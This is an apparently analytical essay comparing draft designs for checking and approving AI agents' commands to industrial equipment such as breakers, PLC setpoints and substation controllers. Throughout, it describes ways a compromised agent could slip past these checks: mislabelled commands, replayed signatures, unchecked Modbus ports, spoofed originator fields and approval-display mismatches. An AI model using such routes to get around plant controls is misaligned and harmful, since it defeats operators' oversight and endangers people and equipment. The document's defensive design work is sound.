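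Schrock's procedure would add steps between 10:05 and 10:09. Before anyone signs, the evaluation point or a component it trusts must issue a random number for this approval attempt and store it. The approver's signature covers that number, so the agent cannot combine signatures from different attempts. Schrock also requires checking the approval against the rules in force at the time of the request. If the plant tightened its approval rules after the engineer signed, the old signature would no longer be enough.

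### When the evidence cannot be checked

At 10:14 nothing indicated that the supervisor had revoked the grant, but the evaluation point refused the command because it could not check. As a general rule, Morrison and Whiteside treat any authority that the evaluation point cannot evaluate as refused.

The opposite rule, accepting commands when revocation data is unavailable, would help attackers. If someone took over the agent and the supervisor revoked its grants, the attacker could keep using the agent to command equipment by cutting the connection that delivers the revocation data.

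If the evaluation point refuses commands whose evidence it cannot check, an attacker can stop a legitimate agent from acting by making valid evidence impossible to check. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge this denial-of-control concern and rely on locally stored keys and revocation data to reduce it. Wrongly refusing a command usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one. After a wrongly refused setpoint change, the PLC continues to hold the old setpoint, and an operator can still make the change at the HMI. A wrongly accepted breaker operation has already changed the plant. This argument is weaker for a plant that depends on its agent's corrections and no longer has an operator watching.

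A refusal also doesn't prove that the agent lacked authority, as Morrison and Whiteside stress. A log entry for 10:14 that read "agent unauthorised" would be wrong, and could lead an investigator to focus on the agent when the real problem was an outdated list.

Schrock's check of approval evidence ends in SATISFIED, REFUSE or INDETERMINATE. REFUSE means the check found a definite mismatch, such as an approval for another asset. INDETERMINATE means some required information was unavailable. Neither result permits the action, and Schrock's test cases require that a timeout not lead to blind execution or a blind retry. Distinguishing the two results would still help plant staff, because repeated INDETERMINATE results suggest a network fault or interference with the network, while repeated REFUSE results suggest a problem with the agent or its evidence. Morrison and Whiteside could adopt the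 distinction without changing which commands pass.

### From a register number to a risk class

Step 2 was easy in the example because the plant had a table linking address 40 to the setpoint of TC-3. The Modbus message doesn't contain this link. According to Modbus Organization's *MODBUS APPLICATION PROTOCOL SPECIFICATION V1.1b3* (2012), the vendor alone decides how register addresses relate to a device's application. The specification also defines an "illegal data value" error, but explains that this error does not mean the value is unsuitable for the process, because Modbus attaches no meaning to register values.

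The risk class depends on this missing information. For every address an agent can reach, the plant's table has to list the asset, the operation, the scale and unit of the value, the permitted range, and the risk class for values inside and outside that range. Morrison and Whiteside don't describe such a table.

Small mistakes in the table can have large effects. Modbus numbers data items from 1 but addresses them from 0, so item 41 has address 40. If item 41 is a setpoint and an engineer copies 41 from a manual into the address column, the setpoint gets the class of its neighbour.

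Sharif's boiler example may contain a mistake of this kind. The agent lowers a burner setpoint by writing to register 40001. By a widespread convention, 40001 is the label of the first holding register (a register that clients can both read and write), and its address in the message is 0. Sharif's gateway sends 40001 as the address instead of 0. If the PLC's manual follows the convention, the write will either change the wrong register or fail because no register has that address.

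Sharif tries to classify commands by function code instead. An agent needs trust level 2 to write a single coil (a one-bit output) or register, and level 3 to write several. But the number of registers is a poor guide to the consequences, since one register can hold a boiler setpoint and ten can hold text for a display. Sharif's own examples depart from these rules, so its gateway needs a table too. The boiler write changes a single register but requires level 3. A command to open a relief valve changes a single coil but requires level 4, because the gateway has a record of that valve as safety-critical.

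The list also omits function codes 22 and 23, both of which can change registers. It requires the highest level for code 43, which can carry requests that change settings but also includes a request that only reads a device's identity.

An agent may be able to access the same data in several ways. Modbus Organization describes devices in which coils and registers share the same memory, so a command to write a coil could change part of a setpoint. One message with function code 23 can write up to 121 registers, which may belong to several assets. The draft has no rule for such a message. A cautiously designed evaluation point would require a grant for every asset affected, apply the highest class among them, and refuse any command to an address missing from the table. The table also goes out of date without warning if an engineer moves a setpoint to another register in the PLC program.

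The evaluation point has to determine the asset and operation from the command that will reach the device. Using the agent's description in the envelope would be simpler, but a compromised agent could describe a breaker operation as a setpoint change.

Das avoids part of the difficulty because the agent's structured request names the device, tag, value and unit before a gateway turns it into a Modbus write. The evaluation point can classify "PIC-12, setpoint, 8.0 bar" without interpreting a bare number, but an error in the gateway's table could still send an approved value to the wrong register. Das treats equivalent values in different units, such as 1.5 bar and 150 kPa, as the same action only if the plant's policy equates them before the gateway computes the digest.

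### Commands with an unknown outcome

Suppose the revocation list is current again at 10:20. The agent presents the engineer's receipt for Q7 in a new envelope. The evaluation point accepts the command and sends the write, but receives no reply.

After a timeout, the breaker may be open or closed. The Modbus Organization specifies that a device does not reply to a request that never arrives or arrives damaged, so the sender eventually times out. The sender also times out if the device carries out the request but the network loses the reply.

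Morrison and Whiteside call the outcome "unresolved" when the evaluation point has accepted and dispatched a command but cannot determine from the process whether it took effect. They added this outcome in the August version, after Schrock pointed out that the draft covered only the time before the action. Das's pseudocode performs the write and returns a result, with no branch for an unknown outcome.

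The evaluation point may not report an unresolved command as either performed or refused. Morrison and Whiteside consider "refused" the worse error because it implies that nothing reached the process. If the log listed the 10:20 command as refused, staff would plan as though the standby pump still had power. With a command to close a breaker, the same error could lead a technician to mistake a live circuit for a dead one.

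Applied to Modbus, the rule gives the following outcomes. The table is a reconstruction from the Modbus specification and the draft:

| Reply to the write | What the reply establishes | Outcome to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the request | The device wrote the register or coil | Performed for the write; the equipment still needs observation |
| Error 1, 2 or 3 | The device rejected the function, address or value before acting | The draft has no term for this |
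| Error 4 | The device failed while attempting the action | Unresolved, unless an observation settles it |
| Error 11, from a gateway | The gateway received no response from the device | Unresolved, unless an observation settles it |
| No reply | Nothing | Unresolved, unless an observation settles it |

The labels do not quite cover errors 1 to 3. The evaluation point did not refuse the command, and the outcome is known because the reply shows that the action did not take effect. An implementation would need another label, such as "rejected by the device".

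A normal reply also doesn't prove that a command had its intended physical effect. Sharif's gateway reports "verified_and_executed" when the PLC repeats the write request. In the boiler example, that reply shows that the PLC stored the value 780, but not that the burner cooled down. Storing the value is arguably the whole action for a setpoint change, but opening a breaker requires its contacts to move, and the reply contains no information about them. Morrison and Whiteside write that a statement about an asset's state corroborates nothing if it is made without observing the process.

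In this design, a retry counts as a new control action. It needs a new envelope and, for a State-change, a new approval from a person, because the plant may have changed since the first attempt. If Q7 did open at 10:20 and an operator closed it at 10:25 to start the pump, a repeated command would cut the power to a running pump. The effects of some commands also accumulate. A jog moves a machine by one short step, so sending it twice may move the machine two steps.

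Writing 178 °C to the boiler controller a second time would usually do no harm, but the draft makes no exception for such commands. The rule causes little extra work for an Adjust action, because the agent can normally assemble a new envelope without a person. For a State-change, an approver has to spend time on every lost reply. The plant would also have to stop Modbus clients from resending commands automatically after a timeout, as many of them do.

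Morrison and Whiteside forbid the evaluation point from determining a command's outcome by asking the agent. The agent has no better information about the breaker than the evaluation point does, and a language model might answer with a plausible guess. The evaluation point can instead read the breaker's position, which needs no new authority because reading is not a control action. A position sensor on separate wiring gives better evidence than the coil that the command wrote. The draft recommends such independent confirmation for functions with demanding safety requirements.

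An observation may still leave the cause in doubt. If Q7 is open at 10:21, the agent's command may have opened it, or a protective relay may have tripped it at about the same time. The draft does not limit how long the evaluation point should wait for evidence, or specify whether a later reading may change the recorded outcome from unresolved to performed.

### Using an approval only once

The engineer's receipt permits one attempt to open Q7. Morrison and Whiteside require the evaluation point to record the receipt as used and refuse any later command submitted with it, even if the outcome of the first attempt is unresolved.

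The record must survive a restart. If the evaluation point kept it only in working memory, a power cut would erase it, and every spent receipt that had not expired would work again. Morrison and Whiteside note that "single use" would then mean one use between restarts, and that power cycles are ordinary events in a plant. Schrock also identified this gap in the earlier version. Restoring a backup could cause the same problem, because the backup would not include receipts spent after it was made. The draft does not mention this.

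The evaluation point must check the record and update it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a receipt could arrive at nearly the same time, and both could pass the check before the evaluation point recorded either. Schrock requires an atomic store for this purpose.

Das's pseudocode spends the receipt and writes to the equipment in one atomic step, meaning that either both happen or neither does. A database achieves this by undoing the first change if the second fails, but it can't undo the opening of a breaker, so the implementer has to choose which comes first. If the evaluation point sends the command and crashes before spending the receipt, the breaker could operate twice. If it spends the receipt first and then crashes, it may not have sent the command, and the engineer will have to sign again. The sequence above spends the receipt first because an extra signature is less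 harmful than a repeated operation. After a restart, the evaluation point should treat a spent receipt without a recorded outcome as unresolved.

Adjust actions usually have no single-use receipt, so protection against replay relies on the nonce and timestamp. The draft does not require the record of earlier nonces to survive a restart. If a power cut erases that record, an attacker could replay a recent setpoint command just after the restart. The evaluation point could prevent this by refusing agent commands after a restart until every earlier envelope has passed its maximum age. Sharif allows a maximum age of 30 seconds, so the wait could be short.

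Single use also fails if two evaluation points can command the same asset but keep separate records. The agent could open Q7 through one and then present the same receipt to the other. Morrison and Whiteside tell plants to assign each asset to one evaluation point or refuse the command. Schrock's guarantee covers every executor that uses the same atomic store, so two evaluation points with a shared store would satisfy Schrock's rule. Morrison and Whiteside do not offer that option, which is awkward for plants with redundant gateways.

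### A record of an action that has not happened yet

Morrison and Whiteside require the audit record to be in the log before step 7, but the record must also state an outcome that is not known until step 11. Read literally, these two rules would block every command. If the evaluation point writes the record afterwards, the envelope arrives without one, and the evaluation point has to refuse the command.

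Splitting the record into two statements would solve the problem. The agent or another component would log the request before the command, and the evaluation point would afterwards log the outcome in a second statement that refers to the first by its hash. Databases similarly log an intended change before making it, so that a crash cannot leave an unrecorded change. For the command at 10:20, the first statement would record the request to open Q7, and the second would record the outcome as unresolved. If the evaluation point failed before logging the second statement, an investigator would see from the unmatched request that the outcome was missing.

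The puzzle probably arose during revision, when Morrison and Whiteside added the unresolved outcome and required the record to include it, but kept the record as a single item in the envelope.

Schrock's August draft separates proof of approval from the record of its use, which Morrison and Whiteside's draft does not do. Before the action, the agent can present an "authorization bundle" containing the exact action and the signed approvals. The bundle deliberately omits any log proof or claim that anyone has used the approval or carried out the action. Once the executor has used up the approval, the approval service assembles a "trust receipt", which adds a record of that use and a proof that the log holds the receipt.

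This creates a second timing problem for Morrison and Whiteside. They want the envelope to contain an approval receipt that the evaluation point can verify against a published state of the log. In Schrock's format, the log proof appears only in the trust receipt, which is produced after the evaluation point has used up the approval. The agent therefore has only the bundle to present when it sends the command. Morrison and Whiteside accept an equivalent to the receipt if it has the same properties, but the bundle lacks the log proof. Their next version could require the bundle before the action and leave the trust receipt for the record made afterwards.

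## Where should the check sit, and which details of the command should it bind?

A command passes through several machines between the agent and the equipment, and a plant could put the evaluation point at almost any of them. The location determines which commands reach the check and how much a command can change after passing it. The check can detect changes only in the details it binds, meaning those it compares with what somebody authorised.

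### Three places for the check

Morrison and Whiteside put the evaluation point on a conduit or at its boundary. They leave the choice of machine to the plant, which could begin with one class of equipment or one high-consequence operation and extend the check later.

Sharif puts a gateway in the buffer network between the enterprise and control networks, which the draft calls level 3.5. The gateway verifies the agent's signed message, sends an ordinary Modbus command to the PLC and signs the reply, so the PLC needs no new firmware.

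In this design every agent carries a passport, a signed description of the agent that the plant's own certificate authority issues. The example passport belongs to a maintenance agent for a boiler and contains:

- the agent's name, type, plant and public key, with a company as its owner
- trust level 3
- permission to read sensors, read alarms and write setpoints
- access to zones 2 and 3 over Modbus/TCP and MQTT
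- a limit of ten writes per minute
- clearance for non-safety commands only
- a validity period from 15 March to 15 June 2026.

The gateway compares the agent's trust level with the minimum for that type of command. An L0 agent is unverified, and the gateway blocks it. An L1 agent vouches for itself and may only read. L2 is for verified devices that send measurements, L3 for agents that an organisation has certified to write, and L4 for agents whose keys are locked in hardware. For example, commands to a pumping station need L3, and commands that change a chemical dose need L4. Sharif applies the same scale to safety commands, which Morrison and Whiteside reject.

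A trust level measures how carefully somebody verified the agent and protected its key. It is a poor guide to whether a particular command is wanted, because a certified agent with a hardware key can still ask for the wrong pressure. The passport doesn't name a person or a setpoint, so the boiler agent could write any setpoint in two zones for three months. The gateway in the worked example does check that the new value lies within a safe range, but the draft doesn't list that check among its gateway requirements or specify who sets the range.

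Das puts the final check at the actuation sink, the last software component that can still refuse a write before equipment moves. In a substation this could be the RTU, and in a robot cell the motion controller. For Modbus it is the gateway that turns the agent's structured request into a register write. In an older plant, all three designs could therefore run on the same device and would differ mainly in what they compare.

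### From 8.0 bar to 18.0 bar

Das splits the decision into two stages. A protected component, which should keep its signing keys off the agent's machine, decides whether to authorise the write. The sink then checks that the write it is about to send is the one that the first component authorised. For a request to set pressure controller PIC-12 to 8.0 bar, the procedure is as follows:

1. The system holds the request without effect and computes a digest of the device, tag, value, units and operating mode.
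2. The first component checks that the request is well formed and new, and that the rules have not changed since the agent made it. It also checks that the device is under remote control, the interlocks are clear, a work permit covers the action and the value is within the allowed range.
3. It records its evidence and issues an authority for this write only: PIC-12, setpoint, 8.0 bar, remote mode, at one named sink. The authority works once and lasts five seconds.
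4. The write travels over the ordinary industrial protocol with a reference to the authority.
5. The sink computes a digest of the write that has arrived and compares it with the authorised digest. It also compares the device, tag, value and mode, and checks that the authority names this sink and is unexpired and unused.
6. If everything matches, the sink spends the authority and sends the write.

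In the worked example of a denial, the first component authorises 8.0 bar, but the write that reaches the sink contains 18.0 bar. The two digests differ, so the sink refuses the write as a substitution and the setpoint does not change. The check works the same way whether an attacker or a software fault altered the message.

Comparing the command with the authority at the sink gives no protection if the agent asks for 18.0 bar from the start. Only the range check in the first stage could stop that request. If the plant had set the range too wide, the first component would issue an authority for 18.0 bar, and the command would match it at the sink.

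An implementation has to read the operating mode from the equipment or from a gateway that tracks it. In the pseudocode, the first component takes the mode from the write request. If the agent fills in that field, it could enter "remote" for a machine that a technician has locked out.

### A grant that leaves the value open

In Morrison and Whiteside's design, a grant for the setpoint of PIC-12 doesn't name a value, so it permits 18.0 bar as well as 8.0. The risk classes prevent only some substitutions. If the interlocked range ends at 9 bar, the evaluation point requires a person's approval for 18.0 bar but allows 8.9 bar in place of 8.0.

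If the grant fixed an exact value, the principal would have to sign again every time the agent trimmed a setpoint. It would be more practical to put a range and a unit in the grant and the exact value in the agent's signed request. Das allows something similar for frequent writes, where an advance decision can cover a set of devices, a band of values and one operating mode until a stated time. The sink still checks each write against an authority and uses up that authority. A compromised agent could choose any value in the band, so the width of the band limits the damage.

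### What each design would catch

The table applies the written rules of the three drafts to five faults and is not based on test results. Two of the faults involve maintenance work. In a lockout, a technician physically locks a machine's energy supply off before working on the machine. A work permit is written permission to do a particular job on particular equipment for a limited time.

| Fault | Morrison and Whiteside | Sharif | Das |
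|---|---|---|---|
| Changed value | Not through the grant; an approval receipt may expose it | Yes, as far as the gateway | Yes, as far as the sink |
| Swapped device | Yes, if the grant names the device and not a whole zone | Partly | Yes |
| Local control or lockout | No rule | No rule | Yes, if the mode comes from the equipment |
| Expired work permit | No rule, but a grant can be set to expire with the permit | No rule | At the first stage only |
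| Replay | Yes, through the nonce, timestamp and single-use receipt | Intended, but the examples leave a gap | Yes, through the single-use authority |

Sharif's agent signs the unit number, the register address and the value, so an attacker can't alter any of them on the way to the gateway. But the signature doesn't cover which PLC the command is for. If two PLCs in the agent's permitted zones both use unit number 3, an attacker could redirect a genuine command from one to the other.

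The replay gap has a similar cause. The gateway checks the nonce and timestamp, but in the boiler example the agent signs only the payload, which contains neither. Someone who recorded the message could attach a fresh nonce and the current time, and the old signature would still be valid. The MQTT example has the same weakness. Signing the whole message would remove it.

When a write has waited in a queue, Das requires the sink to check the mode and interlocks again, but the sink in the pseudocode rechecks only the mode, not the interlocks or the permit. With an authority that lasts five seconds, the write could go out up to five seconds after the permit ended. A plant that chose a longer lifetime for the authority to cope with a slow network would widen this gap.

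### Three conditions from 1972

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a test that suits all three placements. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the study had to assume that some of them would attack it from within. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must meet three conditions:

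- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. Anderson applied this rule to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system therefore counted as part of the mechanism, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely.

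Anderson also recorded permissions in a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write". A grant that names an agent, an asset and an operation is one entry in such a matrix. This works well for a secret file, where the main concern is who may write to it, but for a pressure controller the number written matters just as much.

Sharif's gateway is not always invoked, because it checks only traffic that crosses from the enterprise network into the control network. An agent on a plant-operations server at level 3, or on a SCADA computer at level 2, can reach a PLC without crossing that boundary. The draft's architecture section places the gateways at level 3.5, although its examples name them after a boiler zone and a safety zone, which suggests a position closer to the equipment. Morrison and Whiteside's check sits at a conduit, which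 can be closer, but traffic inside a zone never crosses a conduit, so the check works only if the agent runs outside the zone it commands.

The actuation sink has the fewest routes around it. Das defines the sink as a component that cannot be skipped. This is a useful test, but a plant may have no gateway that passes it. The PLC's own program also changes outputs, and anyone who can load a new program can change what a setpoint of 8.0 bar does. By Anderson's rule, the engineering workstation that loads those programs is part of the security apparatus.

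**Tamper-proof.** An ordinary Modbus PLC can't verify a signature, so it executes whatever commands the gateway in front of it sends. An attacker who takes over that gateway can therefore command the PLC without a passport, grant or authority, whichever of the three designs the gateway runs. Sharif recommends keeping the gateway's keys in secure hardware, which protects the keys but not the plain Modbus commands that leave the gateway. Das concedes that the design fails on any path where the sink has unrestricted write access and skips verification.

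Moving the check into the device would avoid this problem. Sharif describes new devices that have a 32-bit processor running at 160 MHz or more and 256 KB of memory, and that verify signed messages themselves. Existing PLCs that owners can't modify would still need a gateway.

The check should be **small enough to verify**. Sharif's gateway may have to handle four industrial protocols as well as passports, revocation, rate limits, logs and signed replies. Morrison and Whiteside's evaluation point verifies five kinds of evidence, most of them in different formats. Das's sink is the most likely to meet this condition, because it only computes a digest, checks the authority, makes a few comparisons and marks the authority as used. The first stage is larger because it needs the plant's permits, interlocks and rules, and a fault there would produce a valid authority for a bad write.

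The three conditions favour splitting the check between two places. A plant could verify the agent, the principal and the grant at the conduit, where it can run a larger computer. It could then make a short final comparison as close to the equipment as possible. In this arrangement, the Command Authority Envelope could supply evidence for Das's first stage. Neither draft defines that connection, so an implementer would have to decide how the sink recognises an authority that the conduit has issued.

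### Other routes to the same valve

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, define "always invoked" more strictly. Under their definition, a check is always invoked only if every feasible route to the action passes through it, including maintenance and debugging ports, software updates, credential recovery and emergency overrides. They then look for the smallest groups of independently controlled parties that could cause the action without a decision from anyone else.

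The results can differ a good deal from the official workflow. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, analysed a model of the company's own protocol. The ordinary route required five independently controlled domains, but a route that began with replacing a certificate required only three. For PIC-12, the intended route might need the agent, its principal and the evaluation point, while an engineer with a laptop on the PLC's network might need nobody else.

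In Das's example, an agent obtains authority through the proper sink while raw Modbus remains open on port 502 of the same PLC. A command sent to that port reaches the same output without any check. Plants should list every such path, then close it or record it as an exception. Morrison and Whiteside's rule of one evaluation point per asset does not address paths that have no check.

The simplest remedy is to install the gateway in line, as the PLC's only network connection. A firewall that accepts Modbus only from the gateway's address is weaker, because an attacker in the same zone may be able to take over that address. Neither measure stops someone with physical access from plugging a cable directly into the PLC.

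Some of the remaining routes around the check are deliberate. Das lets a dedicated HMI keep its existing controls during a pilot, but the HMI must eventually use the same check or remain a listed exception. Sharif requires a hardware bypass with a physical key for safety-critical systems in case the gateway fails. In an emergency, someone present at the gateway can also create a temporary L4 passport that is valid for up to an hour. Sharif's rollout plan also leaves the main route open at first. The gateway only records unsigned traffic in the first phase and only warns about it in the second. Each phase should last at least 30 days, so the gateway would block nothing for at least 60 days.

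### Telling an agent from a person

Morrison and Whiteside require an envelope for every "agent-originated" control action, but they don't explain how the evaluation point identifies these actions. If it treated every command without an envelope as a person's, an agent could avoid the check by leaving the envelope out. An agent could also work through an operator's open session, for instance by controlling the mouse and keyboard of an HMI, and its commands would then come from a machine that staff use every day. Anderson warned that a reference monitor depends on positive identification of all users at all times.

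In IEC 61850, the main international standard for communication inside substations, each command carries an originator category, a field that looks suited to this purpose. Values 1 to 3 mean the command came from an operator at the bay (the part of the substation around one circuit), in the station or at a remote control centre. Values 4 to 6 mean it came from an automatic function at one of the same three levels, and 7 means it came from a maintenance tool.

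But the client fills in this field itself. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, a configuration entry in that SCADA product sets the level, and a single bit marks a command as automatic. If an integrator connects an agent and leaves that bit unset, the agent's commands look like an operator's.

Some devices also check the command source's name. Siemens's *SIPROTEC 5, High-Voltage Bay Controller, Manual* (2017) describes a setting that lets only one named command source switch equipment at a time. The client supplies this name too. WinCC OA builds it from the computer's host name, the project name and a driver number, and a configuration entry can replace the host name. These names help coordinate correctly configured clients, but an attacker can copy them unless the connection authenticates the client.

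Sharif and Das largely avoid the problem by applying the same rules to different kinds of sender. Sharif's gateway rejects every unsigned message. Das's request format lists operators, agents, production systems, equipment makers and other services as possible principals. However, a plant then has to bring its operators' screens under the check too, which takes more work and could obstruct staff if the check fails.

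To exempt its operators from the check, a plant could give agents their own accounts and network path, keep agent software off the HMIs, and treat any command from an unknown or shared source as an agent's. The evaluation point would sometimes refuse a person's command because it came by an unusual route. It would still miss an agent that somebody had installed on an operator's computer against the rules.

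### Controls that equipment already has

Some equipment already checks part of what these drafts cover. In DNP3, a control station can send a "select" command, which arms an output, and then a matching "operate" command, which activates it. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3* lists the reasons a device can give for refusing, including a missing select, an operate command that came too late, a switch in the local position, insufficient authorisation and a value outside the permitted range. The select step is optional, though, because DNP3 also has a "direct operate" command that doesn't need it, as Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* shows.

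IEC 61850 has a stronger version, where the client sends the intended value with the select command. A breaker controller can then refuse a client that selects "open" but then sends "close". *sSBOes8 incorrectly requires addCause=blocked-by-mode* (Muschlitz, 2022) discusses a conformance test for such mismatches, in which the device usually returns "inconsistent parameters". The selection also reserves the equipment. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, only the client that made the selection can continue the operation.

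Select-before-operate resembles Das's two stages, but the same client sends both messages. It catches slips, garbled messages and two clients trying to move the same breaker at once. A compromised client can still select the wrong breaker and then operate it, because the two messages match. Das would keep both steps and require the sink to verify a separate authority at the second.

Equipment can also restrict where commands may come from. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes how IEC 61850 does this at four levels: the equipment itself, the bay, the station and the remote control centre. Normally only one level has control at a time, but a setting can allow several. A technician in the yard can also turn a physical key wired to the breaker's controller, which then blocks all commands from the network.

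Corna and Oliveira, who work for a maker of such controllers, tested one in two configurations. With control at the bay, it accepted operator and automatic commands labelled as coming from the bay and blocked those labelled station or remote. With the physical key turned, it blocked commands from all three levels. In both configurations, it also blocked commands with an unidentified or undefined origin. The reported tests did not include a remote client falsely labelled as a bay operator, so they show that the controller acts on the label but not whether it can detect a false one. The key is the stronger protection because it blocks commands whatever their label.

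A key like this would supply part of what the table shows is missing from the first two designs. Even if Morrison and Whiteside's evaluation point accepted a command to a breaker under local control, the breaker's controller would block it. The same input could give Das's sink a reliable reading of the operating mode.

The local setting on a bay controller is less certain to stop automatic commands. In *Clarifications on the local/remote concept 2/8*, Rodriguez del Castillo asked an IEC 61850 users' group about this and noted that the answer depended on how each manufacturer had built its device. A reply proposed that devices should normally treat automatic commands like an operator's, with an optional setting to exempt them. On a device with that exemption, an agent's command labelled "automatic" could operate a breaker while the bay was set to local. A plant would need to test this on each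 device model before connecting an agent.

The process industry has its own design, Verification of Request, for handling requests from outside the control system. NAMUR, an association of automation users, describes it in recommendation NE 178. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype around a single water tank. One server authenticates the requester and applies the plant owner's rules. A second server translates the request into a write and checks the plant's state before sending it. NAMUR has since published the recommendation, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

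In the prototype, the requester could only ask to open or close the tank's supply valve, without choosing a register or a number. Before closing the valve, the second server read the water level and refused if it was already below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum. This goes further than Das's interlock check because the server tests whether the requested action makes sense at the current level. The design also limits the agent to requests that somebody has anticipated, which would suit routine operations better than open-ended optimisation.

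The design is weaker on delegation. Pakala and Diedrich explain that the requester's credentials may be just a user name and password. These can identify the software, but they don't show which person authorised it to close the valve.

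## When must a person approve, and what does the approval prove?

Morrison and Whiteside call a State-change that runs without any human decision the gravest failure their design must exclude, so every State-change needs a person's approval as well as a grant. If the grant were enough, a compromised agent in the earlier factory example could open breaker Q7 at any time until 18:00. The agent also needs the duty engineer's signature on that operation, which it can't produce because the engineer holds the key.

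### What the approver signs

Under revision 12 of the receipt draft by Schrock, dated 16 August 2026, an approval to open Q7 would work as follows:

1. The approval service describes the request in an action object, a JSON record of the operation, the target, the parameters, the agent that asked, the approval policy and the time.
2. It puts the record into a canonical form, which fixes the order and formatting of the fields so that every program produces the same bytes from the same content. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
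3. It builds an authorisation context for the duty engineer. This contains the action hash, a hash of the approval policy, the names of the agent and the engineer, a nonce of at least 128 random bits, an audience and an expiry.
4. The engineer's device displays the action, and the engineer unlocks the signing key with a fingerprint or PIN. The key signs a hash of the whole context.

The audience names the system that should evaluate the approval, and the evaluation point compares that name with its own stored identifier. If two of a company's substations each have a breaker called Q7, an approval addressed to one substation will fail at the other.

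Schrock recommends keys that never leave the approver's device, used through WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, but accepts software keys where that is impractical. The draft also describes older systems in which the company running the approval service signs on the approver's behalf. A receipt signed this way shows only that the company claims somebody approved, so it would not meet Morrison and Whiteside's requirement for the person's own signature.

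Some agent frameworks let a reviewer edit a request before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). With Schrock's format, changing a request from 9 bar to 8 changes the hash, so the engineer would need a new action object.

### Five rules against false approvals

Each of Schrock's five binding rules, B1 to B5, stops a different way of passing off something else as a person's consent. The examples apply the rules to breaker Q7:

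| Rule | What the evaluation point needs | A failure the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| B1, digest grounding | A signature it can verify or a digest it can match | The agent fills in "approved by duty engineer", but nobody signed anything |
| B2, action agreement | An approval for the requested action | The agent attaches a genuine approval for Q8 to a command for Q7 |
| B3, verified versus accepted | An issuer's key that the plant stored beforehand | An attacker creates a new key, labels it with the engineer's name and signs a well-formed approval |
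| B4, fail-closed absence | An approval that is actually present | The approval service is down, and the command runs because nobody objected |
| B5, consistency | Identical embedded and referenced copies | The command contains an approval for Q7, but its reference leads an auditor to a different approval |

Under B3, Schrock also requires the verifier to report separately whether the signature is valid and whether the plant trusts the key that made it. A verifier that reported only "signature valid" for the attacker's approval would mislead the plant.

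A refusal is different from a missing approval. If the engineer refuses, the device signs the denial, and the plant can keep it as evidence. If no approval arrives, plant staff know only that they don't have one. To prove later that no approval existed, someone would have to sign a statement saying which records they searched and when, and that they found no approval.

### Who may approve, and how many people it takes

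The initiator of an action may not approve it. In a plant the initiator is usually the agent, so this rule stops an agent from approving its own request with a key that somebody enrolled for it. The rule doesn't stop the principal from approving. A shift supervisor could sign the grant, tell the agent to open Q7 and then approve the operation, so both signatures would reflect one person's judgement. A plant that wants an independent check has to require one in its approval policy.

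The policy can also require several approvers, such as two out of three named engineers (m-of-n approval). Each engineer signs a separate context for the same action, and one signature out of a required two gives no authority. The evaluation point must take the list of eligible engineers from the plant's current policy. If it accepted a list sent with the request, an attacker could choose the approvers. Morrison and Whiteside ask for only one approver, even for the most dangerous State-change, so multi-person approval is the plant's choice.

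These checks count enrolled identities, so they can't detect one person who controls two of them. Schrock also acknowledges that they don't prevent collusion or coercion, although the signatures make it easier to establish afterwards who took part.

The approver directory is a signed list of approvers, their keys and their roles, and it determines whose key counts. If the company running the approval service controlled the directory alone, it could enrol its own key under the duty engineer's name and sign approvals without forging the engineer's signature. Schrock therefore wants the plant's organisation to sign the directory with its own key. If the company running the approval service also runs the directory, each new entry needs a second signature from an administrator or from approvers already enrolled. Verifiers must treat a directory signed only by that company as the company's own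 claim about who the approvers are, but Schrock's reference software doesn't implement this yet.

Even with these controls, the receipt can't show that the organisation checked the engineer's identity properly, or that the engineer hasn't told a colleague the PIN.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

If the plant revokes the engineer's key an hour after Q7 opens, the receipt still verifies offline, because it is evidence about the moment of approval. Schrock forbids implementers from describing an offline check as proof that a receipt is "currently valid". For a new command, the evaluation point also needs recent revocation data.

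A thief who steals an approver's signing key can sign an approval and backdate it. The signature alone doesn't reveal the false date, so the verifier needs independent evidence of the order of events, such as a log checkpoint from before the theft.

The receipt does not prove execution. Matching it to a later event helps, but *NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) describes such a match as weaker than establishing that somebody carried out the approved action.

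The engineer may also sign for Q7 without knowing that the main pump is about to fail and that the plant will need the standby pump. An approval can therefore supplement a check of the process state, such as the water-level test in the tank prototype, but it can't replace one.

### When the display and the action differ

Schrock considers the most serious risk in the protocol to be the presentation attack, in which the approver sees one action but signs another. A compromised approval app could show "open Q8" while sending the signing device the hash for opening Q7. The device would not expose the mismatch, because it signs the hash without displaying the action it stands for. Every check at the evaluation point would then pass, because the signed action and the command both name Q7.

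Schrock lists three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- The signing app must generate the display from the exact bytes it hashed, never from a separate description.
- For high-value actions, the plant registers the display template with its approval policy. The policy hash then covers the template, so nobody can change the layout without invalidating the approval.
- For the most serious actions, a second screen under someone else's control shows the main details. The evaluation point could, for example, send "Q7, open" to the engineer's phone through a separate channel.

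Morrison and Whiteside adopt these remedies and make the evaluation point responsible for them, but they don't explain how it would check what appeared on an engineer's screen. In Schrock's optional method, the signing app issues a signed statement of what it displayed, and the verifier generates the display again from the action object and compares the two. Schrock's companion draft (2026), *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts*, is about this method. A match still doesn't prove that the text reached the screen, or that anyone read it.

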